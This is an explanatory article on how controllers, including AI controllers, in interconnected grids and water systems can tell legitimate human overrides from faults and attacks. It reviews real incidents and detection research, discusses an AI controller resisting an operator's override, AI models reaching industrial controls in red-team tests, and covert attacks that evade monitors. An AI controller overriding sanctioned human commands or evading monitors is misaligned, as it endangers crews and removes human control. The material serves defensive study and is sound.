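# Telling Legitimate Human Overrides from Faults and Attacks in Neighbouring AI Controllers

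## Why a neighbouring controller's deviation is hard to interpret

Operators divide a large power grid into areas, and no single company or computer runs all of them. In each area, software called a controller issues commands to the switches, generators and transformers. A controller may follow fixed rules or be a trained AI system. Power lines connect the areas, so each controller's actions change the conditions in which the others work. Water networks and gas pipelines have the same structure. Neighbouring controllers usually behave as expected, but when one does not (a deviation), the people and software on the other side of the boundary have to work out why.

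A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current on a power line. When one opens in the neighbouring area, the power that line carried shifts to the remaining paths, some of which run through one's own area. If two parallel lines carried 300 megawatts each and one is disconnected, the other must carry 600. If its limit is 500, it heats up and sags, and soon either it touches something or its own protection disconnects it, which pushes the load onto the next line.

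When a neighbour's breaker opens, meters on one's own lines register the change immediately, but not its cause. A repair crew may have opened the breaker on a schedule that nobody passed on. A tree may have fallen across the wires and caused a short circuit. Or an intruder in the neighbour's network may have sent the command to open. A short circuit can usually be distinguished from the other two by a brief dip in voltage just before the breaker opens, but the crew's action and the intruder's may be electrically identical.

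### Controllers, operators and control rooms

Most controllers repeatedly read a sensor, compare the reading with a target (the set-point), and adjust equipment to close the gap. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example in French wastewater plants, where the controller runs air blowers to keep the oxygen in a tank above a fixed level. Engineers choose that level when they commission the plant and rarely change it afterwards.

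In many plants and substations, the control loop runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer wired to valves, motors and switches. PLCs, the networks between them and the screens that display their readings are operational technology (OT), which monitors and controls physical processes, so a wrong command in OT moves physical equipment.

The operator is the person responsible for the process while it runs. From a control room, they watch measurements and alarms, and can change a set-point, take a machine out of automatic control or open a breaker directly. Operators in adjoining areas also telephone each other.

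Systems can depend on each other physically, through data, or both. Opening a breaker redirects power even if no one sends a message about it. *DynaTrust-VVC* (Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava, 2026) simulates a local network with many solar panels, where each panel's controller adjusts the voltage based partly on what its neighbours report. A false reading in one place can therefore cause a wrong command in another.

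### Three questions about one open breaker

An override occurs when a person replaces a controller's decision, setting or reported value. It is a sanctioned override if that person is entitled to make it and acts within that authority. A fault is an unintended failure of equipment, software or communication. A compromise occurs when someone controls or falsifies a system without being entitled to, including by using stolen credentials.

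To place the open breaker among these, one has to ask:

1. Did anyone command the change at all?
2. Who commanded it?
3. Was that person entitled to do so, and acting in good faith?

The question of who gave the command doesn't apply to the fallen tree, because nobody chose that outage. A protection relay did send the breaker a signal, but it was reacting to the short circuit. That leaves the repair crew and the intruder. It is easy to forget that the neighbour's own control software may also have opened the breaker, working exactly as its designers intended, for reasons that nobody outside can see.

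The hard cases are those in which some of the answers are right but the conclusion is still wrong. For example, an authorised operator may mean to open one breaker but open the one beside it. Because a person with authority gave the command in good faith, this is still a sanctioned override, though a mistaken one. The sensible response is to telephone and ask about it rather than counteract it.

When an attacker uses stolen credentials, the neighbour's records attribute the command to an employee, even if that employee was asleep at the time. Any check that looks only at the account name will accept the attacker's command as legitimate.

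A malicious insider is harder to detect because the name in the record is correct, and the person may have the right to open that breaker. Authority to switch a line for the grid's purposes doesn't cover sabotage, so the override is unauthorised, but every record of it can look legitimate. No test of the message can reveal the problem, since only the intention behind it is wrong.

### Obeying an attacker, resisting an operator

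The two most important errors a receiving controller can make are treating a hostile command as legitimate and treating a legitimate command as hostile.

In the breaker case, a controller that obeys an attacker accepts the new power flow as normal and rearranges its own equipment around it, perhaps as the attacker intended. The harm could go well beyond one overloaded line. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, lists possible consequences of unauthorised access to PLCs: tampering with emergency shutdown systems, equipment forced to run outside its design limits, and effects that cascade across interconnected systems.

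Resisting an operator can kill someone. A line between the two areas has a breaker at each end, and a crew working on it needs both open. If a controller treats the neighbour's switching as an attack and keeps its own end live to hold the grid together, it sends current towards people handling the conductor. Crews use earthing and locks to guard against this, but those are the last safeguard. Cutting every link to the suspect neighbour is hardly safer, because it removes more paths when the grid has just lost one. Over time, resisting operators also undermines the purpose of overrides, which exist because control software is sometimes wrong and are of little use if that same software can block them.

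A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Let $p$ be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the command is hostile. Let $A$ be the cost of obeying an attacker and $B$ the cost of resisting a genuine operator. Resisting has the lower expected cost only when

$$pA > (1-p)B.$$

If $A$ is ten times $B$, the break-even point is one in eleven, or about 9%. If they are equal, it is 50%. The comparison leaves out every option in between, such as holding steady for two minutes while somebody makes a call, and $A$ and $B$ are hard to estimate. But it shows that "could this be an attack?" is the wrong test, because nearly anything could be one.

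### Where AI already runs equipment

AI now controls physical plant in several industries, though mostly not the circuit breakers on the grid. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, has put several coordinated AI agents in direct control of the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. The companies report that the unit uses 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and that operators intervene manually far less often. Their announcement doesn't describe how an operator takes back control. Less frequent intervention also makes each override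 look more unusual to any system that learned normal behaviour from past records.

The wastewater plants are much better documented. Veolia, the French utility group, uses a system from the startup Purecontrol that forecasts incoming pollution and sends set-points to each plant's ordinary automation. By July 2025 Veolia had switched it on at 204 plants in the second wave of its roll-out alone. Plant managers can override the system by withdrawing its authorisation, which returns the plant to conventional control. Abitbol and colleagues found that after a plant went live, the AI ran the aeration only 58% of the time on average. At other times, connections had failed, staff had fallen behind on the water samples the system needs, or managers had turned it off on purpose.

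AI controllers ordinarily drop out from time to time, and either a fault or a person can be the cause. Abitbol and colleagues can tell these apart because Purecontrol's data include the authorisation status, which shows whether the AI still had permission but could not operate, or whether someone had withdrawn the permission. An observer who saw only the blowers change their rhythm could not tell which had happened.

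Phaidra, which sells AI control software for industrial facilities, describes a blunter arrangement, a manual kill switch that lets operators take control instantly. Its software also checks continuously that the data connection is working. This is the vendor's own account, and it does not cover what a neighbouring system could see when someone uses the switch.

None of these deployments closely matches the breaker example. The Fadhili agents all work within one unit of one plant. The French plants barely affect each other, since the pipes determine which plant receives which sewage, and Abitbol and colleagues rely on that independence in their statistics. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities mostly use AI on the grid for tasks such as ranking maintenance jobs and forecasting demand. One expert told Wilden that most utilities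 would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents that plan and act for themselves, acknowledges that such agents remain rare in energy and that the few prototypes run against simulators. Having two AI controllers from different companies on either side of a live transmission boundary is still mostly a prospect, though its components are already in use.

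### Why an attack has become a likelier explanation

In August 2026 NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of an active campaign against Siemens PLCs in the United States, with energy and water among the most targeted sectors. The attackers were using AI to write their tools, which reduced the skill and time needed, and they disguised the tools as legitimate monitoring software. The agencies judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance for later disruption. They did not report any physical damage from the campaign.

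Laboratory tests also show that capable attackers are no longer limited to the few groups with deep engineering knowledge. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that, in an isolated test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios and got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The Frenos test covered planning only, and neither test measured how often working plants are attacked.

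As an invented example, suppose that one unexplained breaker opening in a thousand used to be hostile, and that the rate has risen fivefold. Then 995 in a thousand still have some other cause, and an operator who assumed an attack each time would nearly always be wrong. But the operator now needs much less further evidence to justify resisting. With the 9% break-even point from above, the evidence has to be about twenty times likelier under an attack than under an innocent cause, down from about a hundred times at the old rate.

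Some of the evidence that defenders look for gets weaker as AI takes over legitimate control. The warning signs in the agencies' advisory include activity outside working hours, connection patterns that resemble automated scripts more than human operators, and configuration changes with no matching work order. A legitimate AI controller runs all night and produces automated traffic, and an operator who takes over in an emergency may well do so before anyone has written a work order.

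### How far researchers have studied the problem

Hardly anyone seems to have studied how an AI controller should tell a human override of a neighbouring controller from a fault or an attack. The closest work is probably that of Rafy and colleagues, which addresses only part of the problem.

They simulated ten solar inverters (devices that feed a panel's output into the grid), each with its own control agent and three neighbours that send it reports. An obvious defence is to ask whether the neighbours corroborate a strange reading. When a cloud passes over, the voltage moves at several nearby points together; when an attacker falsifies one meter, that reading moves alone. But an attacker who falsifies several adjoining meters defeats this check, because the false readings support each other. So in DynaTrust each agent also tests its neighbours against physics. It predicts the change in voltage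 at neighbour $j$ from the changes in active power $p$ and reactive power $q$ (the part of the flow that supports voltage but does no useful work) at the points $k$ around it:

$$\Delta \hat{v}_j = \sum_k \left( S^P_{jk}\,\Delta p_k + S^Q_{jk}\,\Delta q_k \right)$$

The factors $S$ give the voltage change at $j$ for each unit of power change at $k$. The residual is the difference between the reported and predicted voltage changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual divided by a tolerance of 2% of normal voltage. The agent's trust in that neighbour falls immediately to $e^{-\varepsilon^2/2}$, so a sudden false drop of 3.5% takes trust from 1 to about 0.22. Trust then recovers by 0.2% of the missing amount each minute, so regaining half of what was lost takes nearly six hours.

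The system with variable trust raised the alarm one minute after a coordinated attack on three points began in all 27 runs, while the same system with fixed trust never did. Both versions scored at or near zero for detecting a slow ramp and a replay of old readings.

The harmless event in the main comparison was a drop in solar output, and no operator intervened. The attacker falsified measurements but left the actual power flows alone, so the agents had to decide whether a report was true. With the open breaker, the report is true and an agent's own meters confirm it, but the agent still has to work out why the breaker opened. An operator's switching might even count against an honest neighbour under this scheme. The factors $S$ depend on which lines are in service, so opening a breaker changes them, and accurate reports could stop matching the prediction. The main scenarios do not test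 this.

Evidence has to come from other fields. There is a lot of research on detecting industrial intrusions, but its data fit this problem poorly. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined three of the field's most widely used public datasets and found every moment labelled either "normal" or "attack". A sanctioned override has no label of its own, so a detector trained on those labels cannot learn the category. On one dataset, a standard classifier scored 85% at separating attack from normal, but 38% at naming the type of behaviour, such as a drift or a spike. Kampourakis and colleagues also do not try to infer intent, which is what distinguishes the malicious insider.

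In research on groups of AI agents built from language models, *To trust or not to trust* (2025) presents a method of scoring messages from possibly compromised peers, which still worked when three of four agents were compromised. However, those agents exchange text, with no power flow to check it against. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that deal with each other across company boundaries. It warns that an organisation may build a system on the assumption that the other party is human, and cannot force an AI agent there to identify itself as one. The same warning applies to neighbouring controllers. For grids in particular, *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) surveys recent experiments, including one in which sustained manipulation led teams of language models in a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions. None of the work it surveys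 corrupts the evidence that both the AI agent and its safety check depend on.

*A-CPES* suggests that so little of the work is connected because power engineers and AI researchers use different vocabularies. Power engineers have long written about who may do what, using terms such as work permits, controlled settings and fault records, while AI researchers write about planning, memory and the use of tools. The engineers' vocabulary covers whether the person who opened a breaker had the right to open it, and AI controllers will increasingly need this information.

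## Incidents in which the cause was misjudged

People have made both errors in real incidents, with far more time to think than a controller would have. In Illinois and Florida, officials announced attacks that federal investigators later could not confirm. At a Saudi refinery, engineers mistook an attack for a mechanical failure and restarted the plant while the intruders were still in its network.

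### A contractor's login in Illinois

In November 2011, a pump failed at Curran-Gardner, a small public water district near Springfield, Illinois. An employee called in a computer repairman, who checked the logs of the district's SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition, the software operators use to monitor and control remote equipment). He found a connection from a Russian internet address in June. The logs listed the address next to the username of Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system. Operators had also noticed glitches in the remote access system for two or three months.

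The district told the Environmental Protection Agency, and the news reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a "fusion center" where state police and federal agencies pool information. On 10 November the center issued a report blaming an intruder in Russia, who had supposedly switched the SCADA system on and off until the pump burned out. Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, traced this conclusion to an assumption that a hacker had stolen Mimlitz's credentials and used them to get in. Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, obtained the report, blogged about it and gave details to journalists, some of whom described the incident as the first time a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure.

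Mimlitz had been on a family holiday in Russia. Someone from the water district rang his mobile phone and asked him to look at some data charts, so he logged in, without mentioning where he was. He says he changed nothing. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November and sent people to the site. A week later, its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) stated that ICS-CERT and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion or of stolen credentials, and that no malicious traffic had come from Russia. They were still working out why the pump had failed. Mimlitz told Zetter that the logs indicated an electrical or mechanical cause.

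Mimlitz told the Associated Press (2011) that one telephone call would have settled the matter. The district had his number, since someone there had called him in June.

It was reasonable to suspect stolen credentials, and a credential check alone could not have ruled them out. But if an attacker had used them to wreck the pump, Mimlitz would have denied logging in, and the logs would have contained the switching on and off that supposedly did the damage. Anyone could have checked both. Mimlitz would have confirmed the login if asked, and according to him the logs contained no such switching. The timing was also very weak evidence, because when a contractor logs in every few months, any pump failure will come within a few months after a login.

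Statsforvalteren's *Svikt i vannforsyning etter cyberangrep* still attributes the Illinois pump failure to Russian hackers despite ICS-CERT's correction, citing a *Daily Mail* article. It is a risk analysis for the Norwegian county of Nordland and draws on a 2019 threat assessment. Anyone who uses a list of incidents like this one to estimate the probability of an attack will start with too high a figure.

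### A dosing change in Florida

At about 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw someone log into the plant's system remotely. Colleagues often did this, so the employee wasn't concerned. At about 1:30 p.m. the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye, which the plant uses to control acidity) went from 100 parts per million to 11,000. The employee saw the change and reversed it.

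Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced at a press conference that there had been a cyberattack, but said other safeguards would have prevented any real harm. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, later said in remarks reported by the Tampa Bay Times that detectives had learned that five of the plant's computers allowed remote access for a consultant, and had assumed that an attacker used it. Federal agencies then pointed to outdated Windows software and poor password security. All of this was evidence that an attacker could have got in, but much weaker evidence that one had, because the same weaknesses had been there on all the days when nothing happened.

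In 2023, the FBI said that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. There may have been no intruder, or an intruder may have left too little evidence for investigators to find.

Braithwaite went much further, calling the affair a "non-event" and saying FBI officials had told him their prevailing theory was that the employee who reported the change had caused it himself by accident, "banging on his keyboard". The FBI has not said this publicly. It declined to add to its one-sentence statement, and the sheriff's office said its own investigation was still open. The claim of employee error therefore rests on a second-hand account from one former official, though he was well placed to know.

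A small piece of evidence favours a slip. According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, suggested early on that an operator might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the trailing zeros of the old value. Typing 110 in front of two leftover zeros gives 11,000, the number on the screen. An attacker could also have typed 11,000, but a slip of this kind would explain that particular number.

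A reliable record of whether the change came from a keyboard in the plant or a remote session would have quickly narrowed the possible causes. Nobody has said publicly whether the plant kept one. If Braithwaite is right, this was a mistaken override by someone entitled to make it. Either way, the employee was right to restore the value and report the change, and could do both without knowing the cause.

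### A safety shutdown in Saudi Arabia

Petro Rabigh is a large refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. Its safety controllers were Triconex units, made by the French company Schneider Electric. These units automatically shut a process down when they detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure.

On a Saturday in early June 2017, one of these units took part of the plant offline. E&E News, which reconstructed the events from documents and interviews, reported that everything else seemed to be working normally.

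Accounts of what happened next differ. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the later attack, said at a conference in 2019 that Schneider had examined the unit and its logs and blamed the shutdown on a mechanical failure. Schneider replied, in an update to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), that its staff had not been on site to review the controllers. According to Schneider, the customer removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting the power had wiped their memory, so the laboratory could test only whether they worked. They did, and Schneider sent them back. The plant resumed operations after seven days.

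On Schneider's account, then, the laboratory found no fault in the parts, which is odd support for a mechanical failure. Some invented figures show how much a clean test should have mattered. Suppose that out of 100 such shutdowns, 95 come from failing hardware, 4 from somebody's configuration mistake and 1 from an attack, and that the laboratory finds nine out of ten real hardware faults. With the memory gone, it can't detect the other two causes at all. Then

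$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{no fault found}) = \frac{0.01}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.01} \approx 0.07.$$

A hardware fault that the laboratory missed is still the most likely explanation, at about 66%. But the probability of an attack has risen from 1% to 7%, and the equipment is meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas releases, so a few days spent examining the network would have been justified.

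The intruders had two more months before safety controllers shut the plant down again, at 7:43 in the evening on 4 August. This time six controllers were involved. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. Investigators now looked beyond the controllers and found unusual traffic between the office network and the operational workstations. At first they could not rule out a malicious insider. Then they found the software that became known as Triton, which let the intruders rewrite the code on the safety controllers. The second outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022).

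The intruders probably never meant to cause either shutdown. In August the controllers stopped the plant because the code on their redundant processors failed a validation check. If the malware had worked properly, the safety system might have appeared healthy until the plant needed it, so a controller that behaves as its neighbours expect may still be under an attacker's control.

Better evidence was available in June, though not inside the unit that had tripped. Around 29 May, days before the first shutdown, someone had used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation remotely. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs that preceded the August shutdown, judges 14 of them relatively easy to notice, and estimates that the company could have understood the attack in under ten days. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the laboratory already knew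 the answer when it drew up its list, and a working refinery produces plenty of odd signs that have nothing to do with an attack. But in June it would have helped just to check who had recently connected to the engineering workstations and whether they had a reason to.

### Commands from the operators' own consoles in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, operators at a regional electricity company in western Ukraine watched a cursor move across a screen and open breakers while nobody in the room was touching the mouse. Attackers also opened breakers at two other distribution companies within about half an hour. Roughly 225,000 customers lost power, and crews had to drive to substations and close breakers by hand to restore it.

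Control room staff didn't misjudge the cause for long, because they could see that none of them was operating the breakers. Ukraine's security service publicly blamed Russia within days. American investigators, including ICS-CERT, later interviewed company staff and concluded that outsiders had operated the breakers remotely through the companies' own remote-access and control software. The companies believed the attackers had obtained genuine credentials beforehand.

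This is the hardest of these cases to judge from outside the control room. The substations received ordinary commands from the usual systems under valid accounts, so the commands would have passed a credential check. A neighbouring controller would have seen breakers open with no short circuit beforehand, just as they do when an operator switches a line for maintenance. The scale might have revealed the attack, since operators rarely have a reason to disconnect dozens of substations in one winter afternoon, but the first opening would have looked routine, and the pattern would have emerged only as the damage grew.

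A person at the console could say "that isn't me", and that evidence settled the matter. A neighbour could have learned this by telephone, if the call got through. During the outage the attackers also flooded a company's customer call centre with bogus calls. Operators use a different line among themselves, but the flooding shows that attackers think about telephones. At Petro Rabigh, when the company began sending login codes by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers in its contact lists to capture the codes. A call-back procedure therefore needs a list of numbers that an intruder can't edit.

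### A dam in Norway, and Weiss's warning

In April 2025 a valve at the Lake Risevatnet dam in Norway opened fully and stayed open for four hours. Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* gives the extra flow as 497 litres a second, in a riverbed that can carry 20,000. The owner noticed on 7 April and told the authorities on 10 April. By the summer, news outlets were calling it a hack, and ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) attributed it to a weak password on the web page that controlled the valve.

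In a column of 9 July, *Misguided response to the Norwegian Dam and Oldsmar “cyberattacks”* (Control Global, 2025), Weiss argued that security specialists had again inferred an attack from a vulnerable system and a strange event, without proof that one had led to the other. He noted that nobody yet knew whether the full opening was even intentional. He had made a similar complaint in 2011 about the Illinois report, which his own blog had helped to spread. Once the report was discredited, he told Zetter he was shocked that officials had circulated it without corroborating any of it.

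His column was a reasonable description of what the public evidence established in July, but it seems to have been wrong about what had happened at the dam. In August the Norwegian police said that pro-Russian hackers were probably responsible. SecurityWeek's *Norwegian Police Say Pro-Russian Hackers Were Likely Behind Suspected Sabotage* reported that a police attorney cited a three-minute video of the dam's control panel, which carried the mark of a pro-Russian group. The Norwegian Police Security Service (PST), in its *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), attributed the operation to a pro-Russian hacktivist group without the "probably". It called the operation unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage, and treated it as an attempt to attract attention. The Russian embassy in Oslo called such accusations "unfounded and politically motivated", according to The Star's *Norway's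 security service sees stepped-up Russian espionage in Arctic* (2026).

The best public evidence was the video, which the group had posted on Telegram in April, three months before Weiss wrote. It shows that somebody had reached the control panel, but it doesn't by itself show who moved the valve. Defenders can't count on having even this much evidence. Hacktivists who want attention publish their work, but the intruders at Petro Rabigh deleted their files when they realised that investigators had spotted them.

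The dam case doesn't refute Weiss's broader argument that specialists chase false alarms while overlooking real incidents that engineers have filed as glitches. Old control devices often don't keep the records needed to tell the two apart, and a web search for "cyber" won't find an event that nobody described that way. In one of his examples, a city's SCADA system wrongly moved a valve and flooded some districts without any alarm, and it remains unclear whether the cause was a glitch or a hack.

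Triton is good evidence that the cause of an incident can be misjudged, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Weiss writes of hundreds of similar cases, and even millions of incidents. He counts accidents and errors as cyber incidents, so his totals mix ordinary faults with attacks. The column doesn't name the city or give a list that others could check.

### Who looked first, and which cases became public

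In the three clearest cases of actual or likely misjudgement, the first explanation reflected the profession of the first investigators. A terrorism and intelligence center blamed a foreign intruder, detectives concluded that there had been a crime, and people who service safety equipment looked for a fault in the equipment. Each group reasonably ran the tests it knew, but those tests couldn't detect the other possible causes. An AI controller trained only on attacks and normal operation would have the same weakness.

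The deciding evidence also tended to be outside the machine that had misbehaved, in a contractor's memory, the records of an office network, or what an operator saw while watching a cursor. A neighbouring controller that monitors only power flows and incoming messages has none of this evidence unless someone arranges to provide it.

How strongly a lack of evidence counts against an attack depends on what the system recorded, and these cases differ widely. Mimlitz said that the Curran-Gardner system logged everything, so an attack on the pump would probably have left a trace, and finding none is strong evidence that there was no attack. At Petro Rabigh the processors had lost their memory, so finding nothing there told investigators almost nothing. We can't judge the Oldsmar case in this way until somebody says what the plant recorded.

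These five incidents can show that an error is possible, but they are too few and too far from a random sample to show how common it is. ICS-CERT said it rarely names the organisation involved, and that it did so in Illinois only because the story had already leaked. Much of what is known about Petro Rabigh comes from anonymous sources and unpublished documents. Overrides that a neighbour cleared up with a two-minute call don't make the news, and neither do attacks that everyone still blames on a worn-out part. The ratio of false alarms to missed attacks in the public record is therefore a poor guide to the ratio in practice. None of the five incidents required one controller to judge another within seconds.

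In July 2026, WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* reported disruptive attacks on dozens of water and wastewater utilities in that state. Anyone who had concluded from the Illinois and Florida cases that reported attacks on water utilities are usually false alarms would have been badly prepared for these. WaterISAC, which had raised the possibility of a typing error at Oldsmar, wrote the memo and passed on an alert from Minnesota's fusion center, the same kind of body that had mistaken Mimlitz for a Russian hacker.

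## Noticing that a neighbouring controller has deviated

The employee at the Oldsmar water plant noticed the change in the lye setting on a screen. A controller has to calculate what a measurement ought to be, compare the result with the meter's reading, and raise an alarm if the two are too far apart. Engineers developed this method to find broken equipment, and security researchers later borrowed it to find attacks.

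### Predicting the next reading

Consider a water tank with one flow meter on the inlet, another on the outlet and a gauge for the level. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, describe a program, GeCo, that searches a plant's past records for a simple equation to predict each sensor. For the level of one tank in a research testbed, it found

$$\hat{x}_t = x_{t-1} + 0.192\,q^{\text{in}}_{t-1} - 0.197\,q^{\text{out}}_{t-1} + 0.009.$$

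Here $x_{t-1}$ is the last measured level, $q^{\text{in}}$ and $q^{\text{out}}$ are the flows, and the hat marks a prediction. The small constant at the end probably comes from noise in the records. The residual is the measured level minus the predicted one, and the alarm sounds when its size passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t, \qquad \text{alarm if } |r_t| > \tau.$$

Suppose (with invented readings) that the level was 500, the inflow is 2.5 and the outlet pump is off. The prediction is 500 + 0.48 + 0.009, or about 500.49. If the gauge reads 500.50, the residual is 0.01, which is too small to set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.3. If it still reads 500.00, the residual is −0.49 and the alarm goes off. The gauge may have stuck, the tank may be leaking, or somebody may be falsifying the reading.

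A threshold on single readings misses small deviations that persist. If a slow leak leaves every reading 0.2 below its prediction, the residual never reaches 0.3, however much water escapes. A cumulative test adds the residuals up. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, describe a common version:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta).$$

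The allowance $\delta$ is a little larger than the average residual from noise, so $S$ stays near zero while everything works. With $\delta$ at 0.1 and an alarm level of 1, the leak adds 0.1 to $S$ at each reading and triggers the alarm at the eleventh.

Urbina and colleagues tried both kinds of test on a room-sized water treatment plant, with each threshold set for a 1% chance of a false alarm. Both tests raised the alarm when the researchers falsified the acidity readings, but only the cumulative test did when they kept an acid pump running while it reported that it was off. Most earlier research had used single-reading tests. Urbina and colleagues also assume that an attacker who knows the detector well enough can always stay below its threshold, so they rate detectors by how much damage such an attacker could still do.

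The tank equation doesn't account for whether the inlet valve ought to be open. If an operator opens it at three in the morning for the first time in a year, the flow meter registers the water, the prediction rises accordingly, and the residual stays near zero. This kind of test checks whether readings fit the physics, whereas many other detectors check whether readings resemble past ones and may well flag the operator's action. The difference matters a great deal for overrides, because most are unusual but nearly all produce readings that fit the physics.

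### Watching a neighbour from one's own side of the boundary

A controller rarely has a full model of the system next door, which may belong to another company. But it knows its own equipment, and it can measure or receive the few quantities that cross the boundary. Boem, Riverso and colleagues (2015), in *A Plug-and-Play Fault Diagnosis Approach for Large-Scale Systems*, show how far this gets. They write the behaviour of area $i$ as

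$$x_i^+ = f_i(x_i, \psi_i, u_i) + w_i + \phi_i.$$

Here $x_i$ contains the area's current measurements, and $x_i^+$ is their value one step later. The area's own commands are $u_i$, and $\psi_i$ contains the neighbours' variables that affect it, such as the voltage at the far end of a connecting line. The last two terms are the model's error, $w_i$, and the effect of a fault, $\phi_i$, which is zero while the area is healthy. The monitor computes $f_i$ from its measurements and the data its neighbours send, then checks whether the difference between $x_i^+$ and $f_i$ is too large to be explained by model error and measurement noise.

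A controller can test a neighbour's report using its own model and meter, without knowing anything about the neighbour's batteries or software. Suppose two direct-current networks share a line with a resistance of 0.5 ohms. The controller's end is at 48 volts and the neighbour reports 50 volts at the other, so by Ohm's law a current of (50 − 48) / 0.5 = 4 amperes should be flowing in. If the controller's meter shows 4 amperes, the report fits. If the neighbour reports 49 volts while the meter still shows 4 amperes, the predicted current is 2 amperes, and the residual, which is the difference between the measured and predicted currents, is also 2 amperes.

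Some variables appear in more than one area's model. In the scheme of Boem and colleagues, the monitors share their estimates of these variables, and each adopts the estimate with the smallest uncertainty, which keeps the threshold tight. The areas exchange only these estimates, their thresholds and the boundary variables, so none has to disclose its full model. The scheme is designed for faults, so it assumes that the messages are accurate apart from a limited measurement error.

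Gallo, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Cyber-Attack Detection Scheme With Application to DC Microgrids*, drop that assumption. A DC microgrid is a small direct-current network of generators, storage and loads, such as one that supplies a data centre. Each unit there runs two tests side by side:

- The test of its own state uses the physical connection, as in the example with the two voltages. A false report from a neighbour makes the unit mispredict its own measurements.
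- The test of each neighbour follows that neighbour's successive reports and checks whether one could have led to the next. It does require the neighbour's equations. In return, an alarm identifies the communication link that carries the false data.

The neighbour test can miss an attacker who replays genuine old readings, because those readings did follow correctly from one another. The unit can also check the reports against its physical connection to the neighbour, which may expose the replay if the old reports no longer match the current in the unit's own wires. Gallo and colleagues prove that running both tests leaves fewer attacks undetected than running either alone. They consider only falsified messages between units, and assume that each unit's own meters and commands are secure.

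A unit doesn't know what its neighbour's controller is commanding or what loads its neighbour supplies, so Gallo and colleagues design the neighbour test to make these unknowns cancel out of the residual. In a microgrid, this at first cancelled the attack's effect on the residual too. To fix this, they have each unit send extra values from a small simulation whose equations its neighbours know.

If the operator of a neighbouring unit changes a set-point by hand, the command cancels out of the neighbour test. The test of the unit's own state should not raise an alarm either, because the neighbour reports its new voltage accurately and the current changes to match. But opening a breaker changes the equations themselves, as it does in the trust scheme of Rafy and colleagues, so an accurate report can look false until somebody updates the model.

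Neighbours can also help detect a covert attack, in which the attacker falsifies the measurements inside an area so that they look healthy. A central monitor cannot detect the attack from those measurements. But if the attacker changes the real flow of power or water, some of the change crosses the boundary, where the neighbour has its own meters. Barboni and colleagues designed a distributed detector for covert attacks, and *Towards Distributed Accommodation of Covert Attacks in Interconnected Systems* (2020) extends it with a way to compensate for the attack once a monitor has found it.

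### When a neighbour leaves the network

Areas disconnect for maintenance and reconnect afterwards. When an area disconnects, the remaining monitors would still include a term for it in their predictions unless they were adjusted. Researchers have addressed this with "plug-and-play" monitoring, in which an area can join or leave and only its immediate neighbours have to adjust.

In *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration*, Riverso, Boem and colleagues (2014) simulated a power network of five areas. For the first 40 seconds, power demand jumped up or down in every area, and no monitor raised an alarm. At 60 seconds they introduced a generator fault in area 4 by cutting its inertia (its resistance to sudden changes in frequency) to an eighth. Area 4's own monitor crossed its threshold two seconds later. The software then disconnected the area and retuned the controllers and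 monitors in areas 3 and 5. It left areas 1 and 2 unchanged because they had no connection to area 4.

That departure followed a fault, but Boem and colleagues extend the method to areas that leave while healthy, and the neighbours adjust in the same way. Each neighbour sets the departed area's variables to zero or another fixed value in both its prediction and its threshold, and gives that area's estimates a weight of zero. It then monitors a network with one fewer area, so the loss of flow across the boundary causes no residual.

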